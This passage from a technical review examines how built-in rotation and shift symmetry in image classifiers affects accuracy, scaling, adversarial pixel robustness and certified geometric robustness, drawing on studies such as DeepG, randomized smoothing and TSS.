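On upright pictures, the hybrids were slightly better than the invariant networks, by 0.3 points for ViT-H and 0.5 for ViT-L. Each pair has almost the same number of weights, so capacity does not explain the difference, although each figure seems to come from a single training run. On rotated pictures, the hybrid ViT-H scored 71.6% and the invariant one 84.7%. If a fraction p of pictures are randomly rotated, the hybrid scores 85.0 − 13.4p, which drops below the invariant network's 84.7 once p exceeds about 2%. For ViT-L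 the threshold is about 4%. Relaxed symmetry is therefore a good choice only when pictures are reliably upright, because even a few percent of rotated pictures cancel its advantage.

Symmetry can also be relaxed only during training. Bökman and colleagues cite 2024 work by Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues suggesting that this makes equivariant networks easier to train.

### Learning a transformation from examples

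All these designs require someone to specify the symmetry in advance. In Dinh and Deny's digit experiments, the network can instead use examples to learn the operator that turns its internal representation back to a standard pose. The pictures showed blue handwritten digits on random black and white checkerboards.

The network converts each picture into a list of 70 numbers. Multiplying this list by a 70 × 70 matrix φ is meant to have the same effect as rotating the digit by 36°. If a digit has been rotated by k such steps, applying the inverse of φ k times should restore the list for the upright digit. During training, the network receives two copies of a digit at different rotations, undoes both rotations in this way and is penalised if the results differ. A further penalty keeps φ⁷⁰ close to the identity, so that repeated rotations eventually return to the start. Because the network can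 apply φ any number of times, it can in principle undo larger rotations than those in its training data.

Accuracy on rotations beyond the 72° covered in training was 25% to 32% without the matrix and 86% to 87% with the learned matrix. At test time, the network tries every possible rotation and picks the one whose result lies closest to one of 2,000 stored examples. When Dinh and Deny supplied the correct angle, accuracy rose to between 95% and 96%, so most of the errors came from misjudging the angle. The same approach worked for shifts. It also worked for combined horizontal and vertical shifts after training on only one direction at a time, though in that case the network was given the correct shift.

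Training the method still requires knowing how many steps each picture was turned. Dinh and Deny also acknowledge that nobody has shown such methods to scale to large, complex datasets outside the training range. They do not know in which layer the matrix should act, or how far beyond the training range it can be trusted. These questions are hardest for rotation in depth, where a learned transformation would be most useful because no exact formula exists.

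### Pictures with no natural upright

Built-in rotation symmetry has improved accuracy only modestly in pathology, even though it seems well suited to images of tissue, which have no top or bottom. On PCam, the symmetric ConvNeXt gained 1.85 points when trained from scratch, its smallest gain on any dataset, and the symmetric transformer gained 0.18. After pretraining, the ordinary ConvNeXt was ahead by 0.36 points, well within the variation between runs.

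PCam's size helps explain the small gain. It was the largest of the nine datasets, so built-in symmetry had less missing data to make up for. All the networks also trained on PCam pictures flipped both left to right and top to bottom. The two flips together make a half turn, so the ordinary network had already seen much of the symmetry. The small gain therefore doesn't show that built-in symmetry is useless in pathology. It may help more in a hospital with a few thousand labelled slides than on a benchmark with 262,000 pictures.

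The advantage was slightly larger on tissue from other sources. Hölzl and colleagues tested the PCam networks on Camelyon17, a collection of slides from several hospitals, and the symmetric network scored 2.25 points higher overall and higher on nine of ten slides. *Quick ViTs* reports that its invariant ViT-L also did better than the ordinary one on most measures in classifying white blood cells, whose images also have no natural upright orientation.

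Aerial photographs should be similar to tissue images, because the direction in which an aircraft flies does not change what is on the ground. But neither ImageNet nor the nine datasets used by Hölzl and colleagues test this (FGVC-Aircraft contains photographs of aircraft, not photographs taken from them). Shadows may make the symmetry less exact than in tissue if most of the pictures were taken at a similar time of day.

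### Scaling studies outside vision

Built-in symmetry might become pointless at large scale if ordinary networks catch up as the amount of data grows. Two studies have tested this systematically, neither of them on natural images.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, trained transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. The networks received the objects' shapes and their positions at two moments, and predicted their positions at a third. The study compared an ordinary transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space.

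With little data, the equivariant transformer did far better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap completely, but only when the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of passes over the same data. This may be one reason augmentation did so badly in the ConvNeXt study, where training lasted at most 300 passes.

The equivariant transformer kept a different advantage even with practically unlimited data. For a training budget of C operations, Brehmer and colleagues fitted these curves to the lowest achievable error:

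ordinary: 1.03/C^0.268, equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236.

Over the tested range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant model's error is about half that of the ordinary transformer. The scaling exponents are similar, within their uncertainty, so the ratio stays roughly constant as computation increases. Halving the ordinary transformer's error by training alone would take about 13 times as much computation, since 2^(1/0.268) ≈ 13.

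Brehmer and colleagues measured this large saving in theoretical operations. In their experiments, two models with equal operation counts could differ by up to a factor of ten in real training time, and the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently. In the worst case, slow software could cancel nearly all of the saving.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. Their networks predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, and were trained on up to 34 million examples. They fitted curves in which the error falls as 1/C^γ, where C is the amount of computation, so a larger γ means extra computation helps more.

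| Network | Treatment of rotation | γ | Fall in error from ten times the computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message-passing network | None built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Equivariant, using more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 60% |

The gap also widened when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in GPU-hours, which answers the main objection to the operation counts of Brehmer and colleagues. Augmentation did not change the exponent. When they trained the ordinary network for 100 passes over 1% of the data, it overfitted. Augmentation returned it to the curve it had followed with fresh data, but did not improve on that curve. Penalising the network for errors on rotated copies did not improve the exponent either, and with five copies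 per molecule, each training step took six times as much computation.

However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC combines information from four atoms at a time, which may be why it scales better than EGNN despite using simpler geometric features. The comparison within eSEN is cleaner because only the geometric features changed, and more detailed features raised the exponent.

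These results may not carry over to photographs. The laws of physics have no preferred direction, so when a molecule turns, the forces on its atoms turn with it, and a network must get the rotation right to predict them correctly. A photograph's label stays the same when the image is rotated, and photographers usually hold their cameras upright, so an ordinary classifier can do well on the usual tests without handling most orientations.

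### The case for building symmetry in and the case for learning it

People who prefer to let networks learn symmetry often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps in the short run, but methods that take advantage of growing computation do better in the long run. On this view, symmetry is human knowledge that a large network will pick up by itself, and special layers only make the network harder to scale. Some prominent scientific models support this position. For example, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, has no built-in rotation symmetry, even though its problem has that symmetry exactly. The reversal after pretraining in the ConvNeXt study also supports this position.

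Bökman and colleagues accept that networks learn symmetry, but they see this as a reason to build it in. They argue that if a network will end up approximately equivariant anyway, making it equivariant from the start loses little and avoids about half of the multiplications. They see symmetry as a way to use computation better, which is consistent with Sutton's advice to rely on computation. They concede that their equal split between features that stay the same and features that change sign may not be the best one, and that ordinary layers may be easier to train. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh go further and argue that symmetry changes how hard a task is, so leaving it to be learned becomes a greater disadvantage with scale.

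For upright photographs, a developer who can start from a good pretrained network has little reason to expect higher accuracy from built-in symmetry, while one who trains a large transformer from scratch can use it to get the same accuracy about 15% faster. The choice should matter most for rotated images, but neither study compares networks with built-in symmetry to ordinary networks trained and tested on such images. *Quick ViTs* tested its large networks on rotated images but did not train an ordinary one on them. Hölzl and colleagues did train an ordinary network on rotated images, but measured its accuracy only on unrotated ones.

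## Whether geometric invariance weakens resistance to pixel perturbations

A network that ignores shifts or rotations could be easier to fool with pixel perturbations, a weakness that tests of accuracy and speed do not reveal. Two groups reported this weakness in 2021, and another group reported the opposite in 2025.

### A white dot and a black dot

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) starts with a task that has only two images, a white dot and a black dot in the same place on a grey background. The background has the value 0, the white dot 1 and the black dot −1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and chooses the label by the sign of the sum. The best linear classifier for this task puts all its weight on the dot's pixel. An attacker has to turn the dot completely grey, a change of Euclidean length 1, to reach the decision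 boundary, where the sum is zero.

If the sum must also stay the same under every cyclic shift of any picture, all d pixels need the same weight, so the sum depends only on total brightness. The total is 1 for the white dot, and an attacker can bring it to zero by subtracting 1/d from every pixel. The length of this change is √(d · 1/d²) = 1/√d. For a 32 × 32 picture, the length is 1/32, and each pixel changes by less than one brightness level of an ordinary image file.

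Requiring only the label, and not the exact sum, to stay the same under every shift doesn't help. Let S(x) be the sum of a picture's pixels divided by √d, and let w be the list of weights, scaled to length 1. The classifier's average output over all shifts of x is S(w)S(x). The gap between the two classes can't exceed the gap between these averages. S(w) reaches its maximum of 1 only when all the weights are equal, so equal weights give the widest possible gap.

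Although neural networks are not generally linear, Singla and colleagues prove that some infinitely wide two-layer networks learn a linear boundary when trained on exactly these two pictures. A fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel, learns to classify by the dot, while a convolutional network with global average pooling learns to classify by total brightness. When Singla and colleagues trained networks of finite width, the distances to the boundary were close to the predicted 1 and 1/√d.

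The extreme weakness in the example comes from combining shift invariance with a linear boundary, not from shift invariance alone. Suppose a classifier adds the brightest and darkest values in the picture and labels the picture "white" if the sum is positive. Its output is the same for every shift, but to fool it, an attacker has to darken the dot to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5, a change of length 0.71 at any resolution.

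### Shift invariance in trained networks

Singla and colleagues tested networks on real data with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that uses gradients to search for pixel perturbations up to a size limit ε. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, fully connected networks were about as accurate on unperturbed images as fully shift-invariant convolutional networks, but withstood the attack better, especially when ε was large.

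The most informative experiment varies only the padding. Each network has one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST picture, so without padding a filter fits in only one position and the network is fully connected. Padding that wraps the picture around gives the filter more positions, and averaging over them makes the network less sensitive to shifts. As the padding grew from 0 to 28 pixels, consistency under random shifts rose from 18% to 98%, and the more consistent networks were easier to fool.

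The evidence from larger networks is weaker. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was more robust than newer ones but less consistent under shifts (78% compared with more than 85%). Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 78% and 84%, were more robust than two ResNets with 87% and 88%. But these networks also differ in depth, filter size and how they combine information. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the less shift-invariant networks also had lower ordinary accuracy, so the comparison did not isolate invariance. The attack took only ten steps from one random start, so it may have come closer to the worst case for some designs than for others.

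Singla and colleagues also found a case where the shift-invariant network is more robust. They built one dataset from random vectors at right angles to each other and another from waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average length of the perturbation needed to change the label.

| Data and network | 50 vectors per class | 100 vectors per class | 200 vectors per class |
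| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, and the class already contains both. Shifts of a random vector, however, point in new directions, so a shift-invariant network has to separate many more directions. All the waves have a total brightness of zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate them. The convolutional network must therefore have learned a curved boundary, and its invariance did no harm in this case.

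### Rotation and the accuracy trade-off

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, argue that a similar trade-off holds for rotations as well as shifts. Their theorem concerns an artificial picture with a central pixel X₀ and d other pixels. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₀ equals Y with probability p ≥ 1/2. Each other pixel is Gaussian with mean 2cₜY/√d and variance 1, where the signs cₜ form a fixed pattern. A transformation moves these d pixels cyclically by a random multiple of m places and leaves X₀ in place, much as a quarter turn moves everything except the centre.

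If a classifier has an accuracy of at least 1 − η on transformed pictures, Kamath and colleagues prove that its accuracy under pixel changes of up to 4/√d is at most

1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p.

For p = 0.6, a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of transformed pictures can correctly classify at most 40% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only X₀ achieves 60% accuracy on both.

The proof works because a change of 4/√d per pixel is enough to turn a typical picture of one class into a typical picture of the other, in any orientation. But the same bound holds for untransformed pictures, so a classifier with 90% accuracy on upright pictures can't exceed 40% accuracy under attack even if it can't handle rotations at all. Tsipras and colleagues had already proved this conflict between accuracy and pixel robustness in a similar model. Kamath and colleagues show that rotation is an extra demand,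 since the best classifier for upright pictures can drop from at least 97% accuracy to at most 85% when the pixels move, but they don't show that meeting this demand worsens the conflict with pixel robustness.

The experiments in *Can we have it all?* are better evidence. Ordinary and rotation-equivariant convolutional networks were trained with random rotations over increasingly wide ranges, up to 180° either way. As the range grew, the networks' predictions changed less often under rotation and more often under PGD attacks. The supplement reports that an ordinary network's accuracy on attacked MNIST digits fell from around 65% without rotations in training to 20% with the full range. The average distance to the decision boundary fell from about 5 to less than 4.

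The trend appears when augmentation increases within a single design, so it doesn't show that equivariant layers themselves reduce pixel robustness. Rotation training also makes the task harder for a network of fixed size. On CIFAR-10 it lowered VGG16's ordinary accuracy from 92.9% to 85.0%, and the harder task may also explain some of the lost robustness.

### Training for both kinds of robustness

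Training a network on rotations and then on pixel attacks, or the reverse, fails because the network loses most of what it learned first. CuSP, a method from Kamath and colleagues, instead makes both harder in stages. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, drops several times during training. At each drop, CuSP widens the range of random rotations, for example from 120° to 150° to 180°, and raises the limit for pixel attacks from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. It randomly rotates each training picture before applying the pixel attack.

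The table gives results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with random rotations of up to 180° either way and pixel attacks of up to 8/255.

| Training | Untransformed | Rotated | Under pixel attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | under 0.1% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Pixel attacks, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotations, then pixel attacks | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
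| Both at full strength | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| CuSP | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |
| Rotations, then CuSP | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

CuSP beats full-strength training on all three measures, so part of the apparent trade-off came from the training procedure. Most of the gain in ordinary accuracy comes from raising the pixel limit gradually. Doing so with rotations at their full range from the start gave 62.2% accuracy, while gradually widening only the rotations gave 58.1%. Training on pixel attacks alone did not improve robustness to rotations, which matches the results of earlier attack experiments.

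Ordinary accuracy fell even more steeply than accuracy under pixel attack, so the latter's drop from 44.9% to 32.8% does not by itself show a loss of robustness. The network trained on pixel attacks alone kept about 56% of its correct answers under attack, and the one trained on both at full strength kept about 60%. But with TRADES, another way to train against pixel attacks, the share fell from 59% to 48%.

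The attack seems strong enough for these comparisons. In the supplement, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy by less than two points for the pixel-trained network and by less than half a point for the network trained on both.

### When a model is too invariant

More resistance to pixel perturbations is not always better. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies perturbations that change what a picture shows without changing the model's prediction. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a model trained to ignore such changes still classifies it as a 3. That model is too invariant to pixel changes, whereas the usual failure is being too sensitive to them.

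Tramèr and colleagues produced such pictures automatically by taking an MNIST digit and finding the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then changed the first digit's pixel values towards the second's, within a fixed limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled samples of both kinds of picture. With a limit of 0.4 of the brightness range, people gave a new label to 37% of the automatic pictures and 88% of the handmade ones.

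One model was certified to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 63% of the automatically generated pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it assumed that the original label was still right after the change. Undefended networks had less of this problem. With changes limited to 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33% of the pictures that people now labelled differently, while a network trained against changes of up to 0.3 gave it to none.

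Geometric invariance can help stop a model from ignoring pixel changes that alter what an image shows. If a rotated 3 is only a small pixel change away from a 5, a model that recognises both can't also ignore all changes of that size. When Tramèr and colleagues trained models on small rotations and shifts combined with pixel attacks, high accuracy became harder to reach as the limit on pixel changes rose, and the resulting models agreed with people more often. Some of the pixel robustness a network loses this way came from ignoring changes it should have noticed. Even with this training, networks trained against large pixel changes agreed with people less often than an undefended one did.

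This probably explains little of the trade-off on CIFAR-10, because Kamath and colleagues limited perturbations to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite larger ones, of 25/255 and 32/255, that can change what people see in those photographs.

### Networks with rotation-equivariant layers

Built-in rotation symmetry has not always reduced pixel robustness. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared equivariant and ordinary networks with the same number of weights. They attacked both kinds with rotations of up to 10°, shifts of up to 3 pixels, and Xiao and colleagues' warp attack. The table gives the share of attacks that changed a correct answer.

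| Dataset and network | Rotations and shifts | Warps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 6.2% | 92.6% |
| MNIST, group convolution | 3.4% | 80.1% |
| MNIST, harmonic network | 20.5% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, group convolution | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 6.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet, rotating filters | 5.7% | not tested |

The CIFAR-10 failure rates for rotations and shifts are suspiciously high. The ordinary network failed on 88.4% of transformed copies, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. Dumont and colleagues also found that birds were the only class it reliably recognised after a transformation. They inferred that it had learned nearly invariant features for birds, but the same result would appear if the network called almost every transformed picture a bird. An error in preparing the transformed pictures could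 cause that, so the apparent advantage of group convolution on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that it helps.

Pixel attacks fooled both kinds of network in almost every case, and Dumont and colleagues concluded that equivariance added no significant protection. Their test could hardly have detected a loss of protection either. DeepFool, one of the two attacks, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it nearly always succeeds. Comparing the sizes of the perturbations would have been more informative.

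Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report a large gain in pixel robustness. Their main design sends the image through three parallel branches, which apply ordinary filters, filters in four orientations, and filters on resized copies. Ordinary layers then process the combined features. On CIFAR-100, under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.01, this network scored 29.6% and an ordinary one 2.5%. The rotation branch without the scale branch gave 24.7%, and the scale branch without the rotation branch gave 21.3%.

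A second network had quarter-turn symmetry in all ten convolutional layers and no training on PGD attacks. Its accuracy under those attacks nearly matched that of an ordinary network trained on them. The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Limit ε | Ordinary, trained on PGD attacks | Quarter-turn symmetric, no attacks in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.02 | 60.4% | 58.9% |
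| 0.03 | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 42.1% | 37.8% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, or about 0.031, Kamath and colleagues measured 47.7% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on PGD attacks and 0% for one with ordinary training. Dumont and colleagues also used FGSM, a one-step attack that is normally weaker than PGD, and it fooled their equivariant networks almost every time.

Wang and colleagues don't state the number or size of their PGD steps, so their attack may have been too weak. They also don't say whether the limit applied before or after normalisation, which divides CIFAR-10 pixel values by about 0.25. If it applied afterwards, a limit of 0.03 would allow a change of only about 2/255 in the original picture. That would make their scores less remarkable, though it wouldn't explain the gap between their own networks. They don't report the networks' sizes or their accuracy on unattacked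 pictures either, so the symmetric networks may have been larger, or more accurate before the attack.

The ranking also changes on CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and other corruptions. At a limit of 0.01, the ordinary network averaged 7.3%, the design with only a rotation branch 13.6%, and the three-branch design 2.9%. A general gain in pixel robustness should persist when the pictures are slightly noisy.

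### Whether the theorems support the gain

Wang and colleagues prove that in an equivariant network, under certain conditions, the gradient of the difference between two labels' scores has the same size at a picture and at its rotated copy. This gradient determines how quickly small pixel changes can shrink the difference. A picture's four quarter-turn orientations are therefore about equally easy to attack, but all four could be very easy to attack. Averaging any fragile network over the four quarter turns produces a network that satisfies the theorem, even if tiny perturbations still fool it.

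According to a second theorem, the gradient changes much less when a pixel change moves a picture along its orbit than when it takes the picture off the orbit. Under quarter turns, however, an orbit is just four separate pictures, so no small change can move a picture along it. The proof also doesn't limit how the gradient behaves off the orbit, and almost all pixel perturbations go off it. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect the measured gain. The three-branch network isn't fully equivariant either, because it includes ordinary filters.

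### Why the studies disagree

The size of the transformation group could account for much of the disagreement. In the dot example, a linear classifier that ignores quarter turns has to give the same weight to only four pixels. An image's distance to the boundary is then 1/√4 = 1/2 at any resolution, compared with 1/32 for cyclic shifts of a 32 × 32 picture. Ignoring rotations by any angle would spread the weight over a ring of pixels. For a dot 10 pixels from the centre, the ring contains about 63 pixels, and the distance is about 1/8. On this reasoning, quarter-turn symmetry should do much less harm than full rotation augmentation or shift invariance. The calculation covers only linear classifiers, but it fits the order of the reported effects.

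The studies also compare different things. Singla and colleagues compare convolutional networks with networks that have little or no built-in shift invariance. Wang and colleagues compare convolutional networks with each other, so their ordinary network already has much of the shift invariance that Singla and colleagues blame for lower robustness. Kamath and colleagues find that robustness falls as they add rotated training pictures, but this changes the task as well as the symmetry. The results also depend on the data, as the examples with waves and random vectors show.

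A fair test for rotation would compare networks that match in size and in accuracy on unperturbed images, and differ only in their symmetry. It would attack each network with many PGD steps and with methods that do not use gradients. Dumont and colleagues matched the number of weights, and Kamath and colleagues used up to 100 steps, but neither study did both.

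## Proofs and input normalisation for single predictions

A certificate proves that no transformation in a stated range can change a classifier's prediction for one picture, which a failed attack cannot prove. Other methods rotate or crop each picture in a consistent way before classifying it. Neither approach changes the network's architecture.

### Enclosing every pixel value

A picture can be rotated by infinitely many angles between 10° and 11°, so no program can test them all. But a program can calculate lower and upper limits on each pixel's value that hold at every angle in the range, and use them to calculate limits on each label's score. If the lower limit for the correct label is above the upper limit for every other label, no rotation in the range can change the model's answer.

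The simplest limits on pixel values are intervals, such as "between 0.2 and 0.6", but they ignore that all pixels depend on the same angle. Suppose two pixels p and q brighten equally from 0 to 1 as the picture turns, and the correct label leads by 0.2 + p − q. The true lead is always 0.2, because p and q are always equal. But intervals also allow p = 0 with q = 1, which gives a lead of −0.8, so the proof fails.

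*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which bounds each pixel's value between two straight lines, both functions of the rotation angle. The paper's example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit over a range of 45°, or 0.79 radians. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Of the lines that never rise above these five points, the one with the highest average value is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle in radians.

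Between the samples, the true value may fall below the line. DeepG therefore calculates how fast the gap between the two can change. If the gap is r in the middle of an interval of angles of width w, and changes by at most L per radian, it is at least r − Lw/2 throughout that interval. Shorter intervals give a tighter bound. In the example, DeepG has to lower the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is valid at every angle.

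A second program carries the lines through the network layer by layer. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative loosens the limits, so it helps to split the range and prove each piece separately. For rotations of up to 30° either way on MNIST, splitting the range into 6° pieces certified 86% of the images, and 1° pieces certified 98%.

For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images the network classified correctly, while intervals certified 28.4%. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction on MNIST, DeepG certified 77.0% and intervals certified none.

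A picture without a certificate may still be robust. In one MNIST network trained on shifted digits, random shifts fooled the network on 4.0% of the pictures and DeepG certified 46.5%, so about half remained undecided. Adding pixel attacks to the training reduced the undecided share to 22%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the program treats loose limits much like pixel noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify.

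DeepG was also slow, taking 40 minutes per picture when Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reran it on CIFAR-10 in *Certified geometric robustness*. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It certified the same 65% of all test pictures in 1.9 seconds each, which is again 87.8% of the 74% that the network classified correctly. An interval method reached only 23% on this network, even with pieces two millionths of a degree wide.

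Super-DeepG also certified a network's predictions for rotations of up to 5° on 18% of pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The network had no special training for rotations. Cohen and colleagues want to verify systems that detect runways for landing aircraft, but the method so far handles only classification.

### Votes that come with a safe range

Bounding becomes too loose or too slow for the largest networks. Smoothing needs only the network's answers. Like the voting defence of Engstrom and colleagues, it takes a vote over randomly transformed copies, here turned by angles drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, derive a safe range from the vote, which the earlier defence lacked. If the winner's share is at least p_A and every other label's share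 is at most p_B, the result can't change for rotations of up to

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

If an attacker first rotates the image by γ, this only shifts the centre of the bell curve by γ. A small shift changes the probability of any set of angles by a limited amount, so a class with a clear lead stays ahead. With σ = 30°, the prediction is safe against rotations of up to 38° in either direction if the top two classes have shares of 90% and 10%, but less than 8° if the shares are 60% and 40%.

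The software estimates the vote shares from a finite sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, which was 99% in the tests by Fischer and colleagues. The certificate applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network.

### Why rotations are harder than shifts

The formula assumes that a turn by γ followed by a turn by β equals one turn by γ + β. Cyclic shifts by whole pixels meet this condition, since shifting by three pixels and then by two is the same as shifting by five. Interpolation breaks it. For example, if a row of zeros with a single 1 is shifted by half a pixel, blending neighbours turns the 1 into 1/2, 1/2. A second half-pixel shift gives 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, whereas a single shift by one whole pixel keeps the 1 intact. Two turns of 15° likewise blur a picture more than one turn of 30°.

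Fischer and colleagues therefore calculate a limit E on the Euclidean distance between a picture rotated twice and the same picture rotated once. They then make the classifier inside the vote robust to any pixel change of size E by taking a second vote over copies with random pixel noise. On MNIST, they use 200 angles with 10,000 noisy copies each, which requires two million classifier runs per picture.

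*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses noise differently. It rotates the picture to a series of closely spaced angles, 556 in one CIFAR-10 calculation, and certifies a radius R of safe pixel changes around each copy. It also calculates an upper limit M on the distance from any rotated version in the range to its nearest copy. If M is smaller than R, the safe regions cover the whole range.

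The table gives the share of all test pictures that each method both classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | Transformation | Method | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | Bounding, Super-DeepG | 98% |
| MNIST | Rotation up to 50° | Smoothing, TSS | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | Bounding, Super-DeepG | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | Smoothing, TSS | 70.6% |
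| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 30° | Smoothing, TSS | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shift up to 20 pixels | Smoothing, TSS | 80.8% |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation up to 5° | Bounding, Super-DeepG | 18% |
| ImageNet | Rotation up to 30° | Smoothing, TSS | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | Shift up to 100 pixels | Smoothing, TSS | 50.0% |

The networks differ between methods, so the table can't be used to rank them. The shift figures also need some caution because Li and colleagues fill the gap at the border with a mirror image and assume that two shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum. But a column of pixels that has left the frame doesn't return when the picture moves back.

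On ImageNet, the certified defence against rotations made the network hardly more robust in practice. The undefended network scored 74.4% on unrotated pictures and 37.0% under the strongest rotation attacks that Li and colleagues tried. The certified network scored 37.8% under the same attacks, though its robustness was proven for 30.4% of the pictures.

### What a geometric certificate leaves open

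Most of these certificates start from the original image, but a deployed system may receive one that someone has already rotated. This makes no difference for pixel perturbations, because if the prediction is constant within a distance r of the received image, and the original lies within r, both have the same label. It does matter for rotations, because interpolation changes the image, so rotating it back does not restore the original.

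Fischer and colleagues offer two solutions. One calculates, pixel by pixel, a set containing every original that could have produced the received image. This takes a lot of computation and gives looser bounds. The other estimates the interpolation error from the training images and assumes that the error is similar on new ones. With the second method, they certified that 91 of 100 MNIST digits rotated by an attacker kept the label of the unrotated original, and that this label was correct.

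A certificate for rotations also doesn't cover warps. *GSmooth* (2022) points out that the smoothing methods above handle only simple transformations with convenient mathematical properties. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, 2021) extends smoothing to general displacement fields.

Robustness to rotations and shifts can also fail when small pixel changes are added. The CIFAR-10 networks that Rowe and colleagues trained against rotations and shifts fell from about 82% accuracy to 0% when the attack added a small pixel perturbation. Their best training method for the combination reached 35%. Li and colleagues can certify some combinations. On ImageNet, they certified 26.6% accuracy for rotations of up to 30° with brightness changes of up to 20% and a pixel perturbation of Euclidean length 0.05, which is tiny for a picture of this size.

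### When the correct output should turn too

All these certificates prove that the answer stays the same, which is the wrong requirement for some tasks. A program that predicts a path from a drone's camera picture should turn the path when the drone turns. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, redefine robustness for such cases. Let x′ be any picture within a small distance ε of x, and let g be any transformation in the task's symmetry group. The model f is robust at x if the distance between

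f(x) and g⁻¹f(gx′)

never exceeds a limit δ. The g⁻¹ turns the output back before the comparison, so a path that turned correctly counts as unchanged.

Checking this directly means searching over all small perturbations and all transformations together. If the model is equivariant, f(gx′) = g f(x′), so g⁻¹f(gx′) = f(x′), and the ordinary robustness check at a single orientation is enough. For a classifier with exact quarter-turn invariance, a certificate against pixel changes to the upright picture therefore also covers the same changes to its three rotated copies, with no extra computation.

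The task itself must have the symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues note that treating all rotated copies as equivalent may suit outlining cell nuclei but not reading digits. The model must also be equivariant in practice, and they warn that interpolation can destroy its equivariance.

Smoothing can supply a certificate for an equivariant model that lacks one, as long as the noise respects the symmetry. Independent noise of equal strength on every pixel respects quarter turns, because they only rearrange pixels. In one test on models that predict the forces in molecules, the guaranteed limits on the change in the predicted forces were 2 to 13 times smaller than the models' average errors. But these guarantees covered only displacements of at most two femtometres, roughly the width of a proton.

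### Turning the picture to a standard position

Canonicalisation runs an ordinary classifier only once, whereas averaging over a group runs it once per transformation. The difficulty is choosing the standard position consistently.

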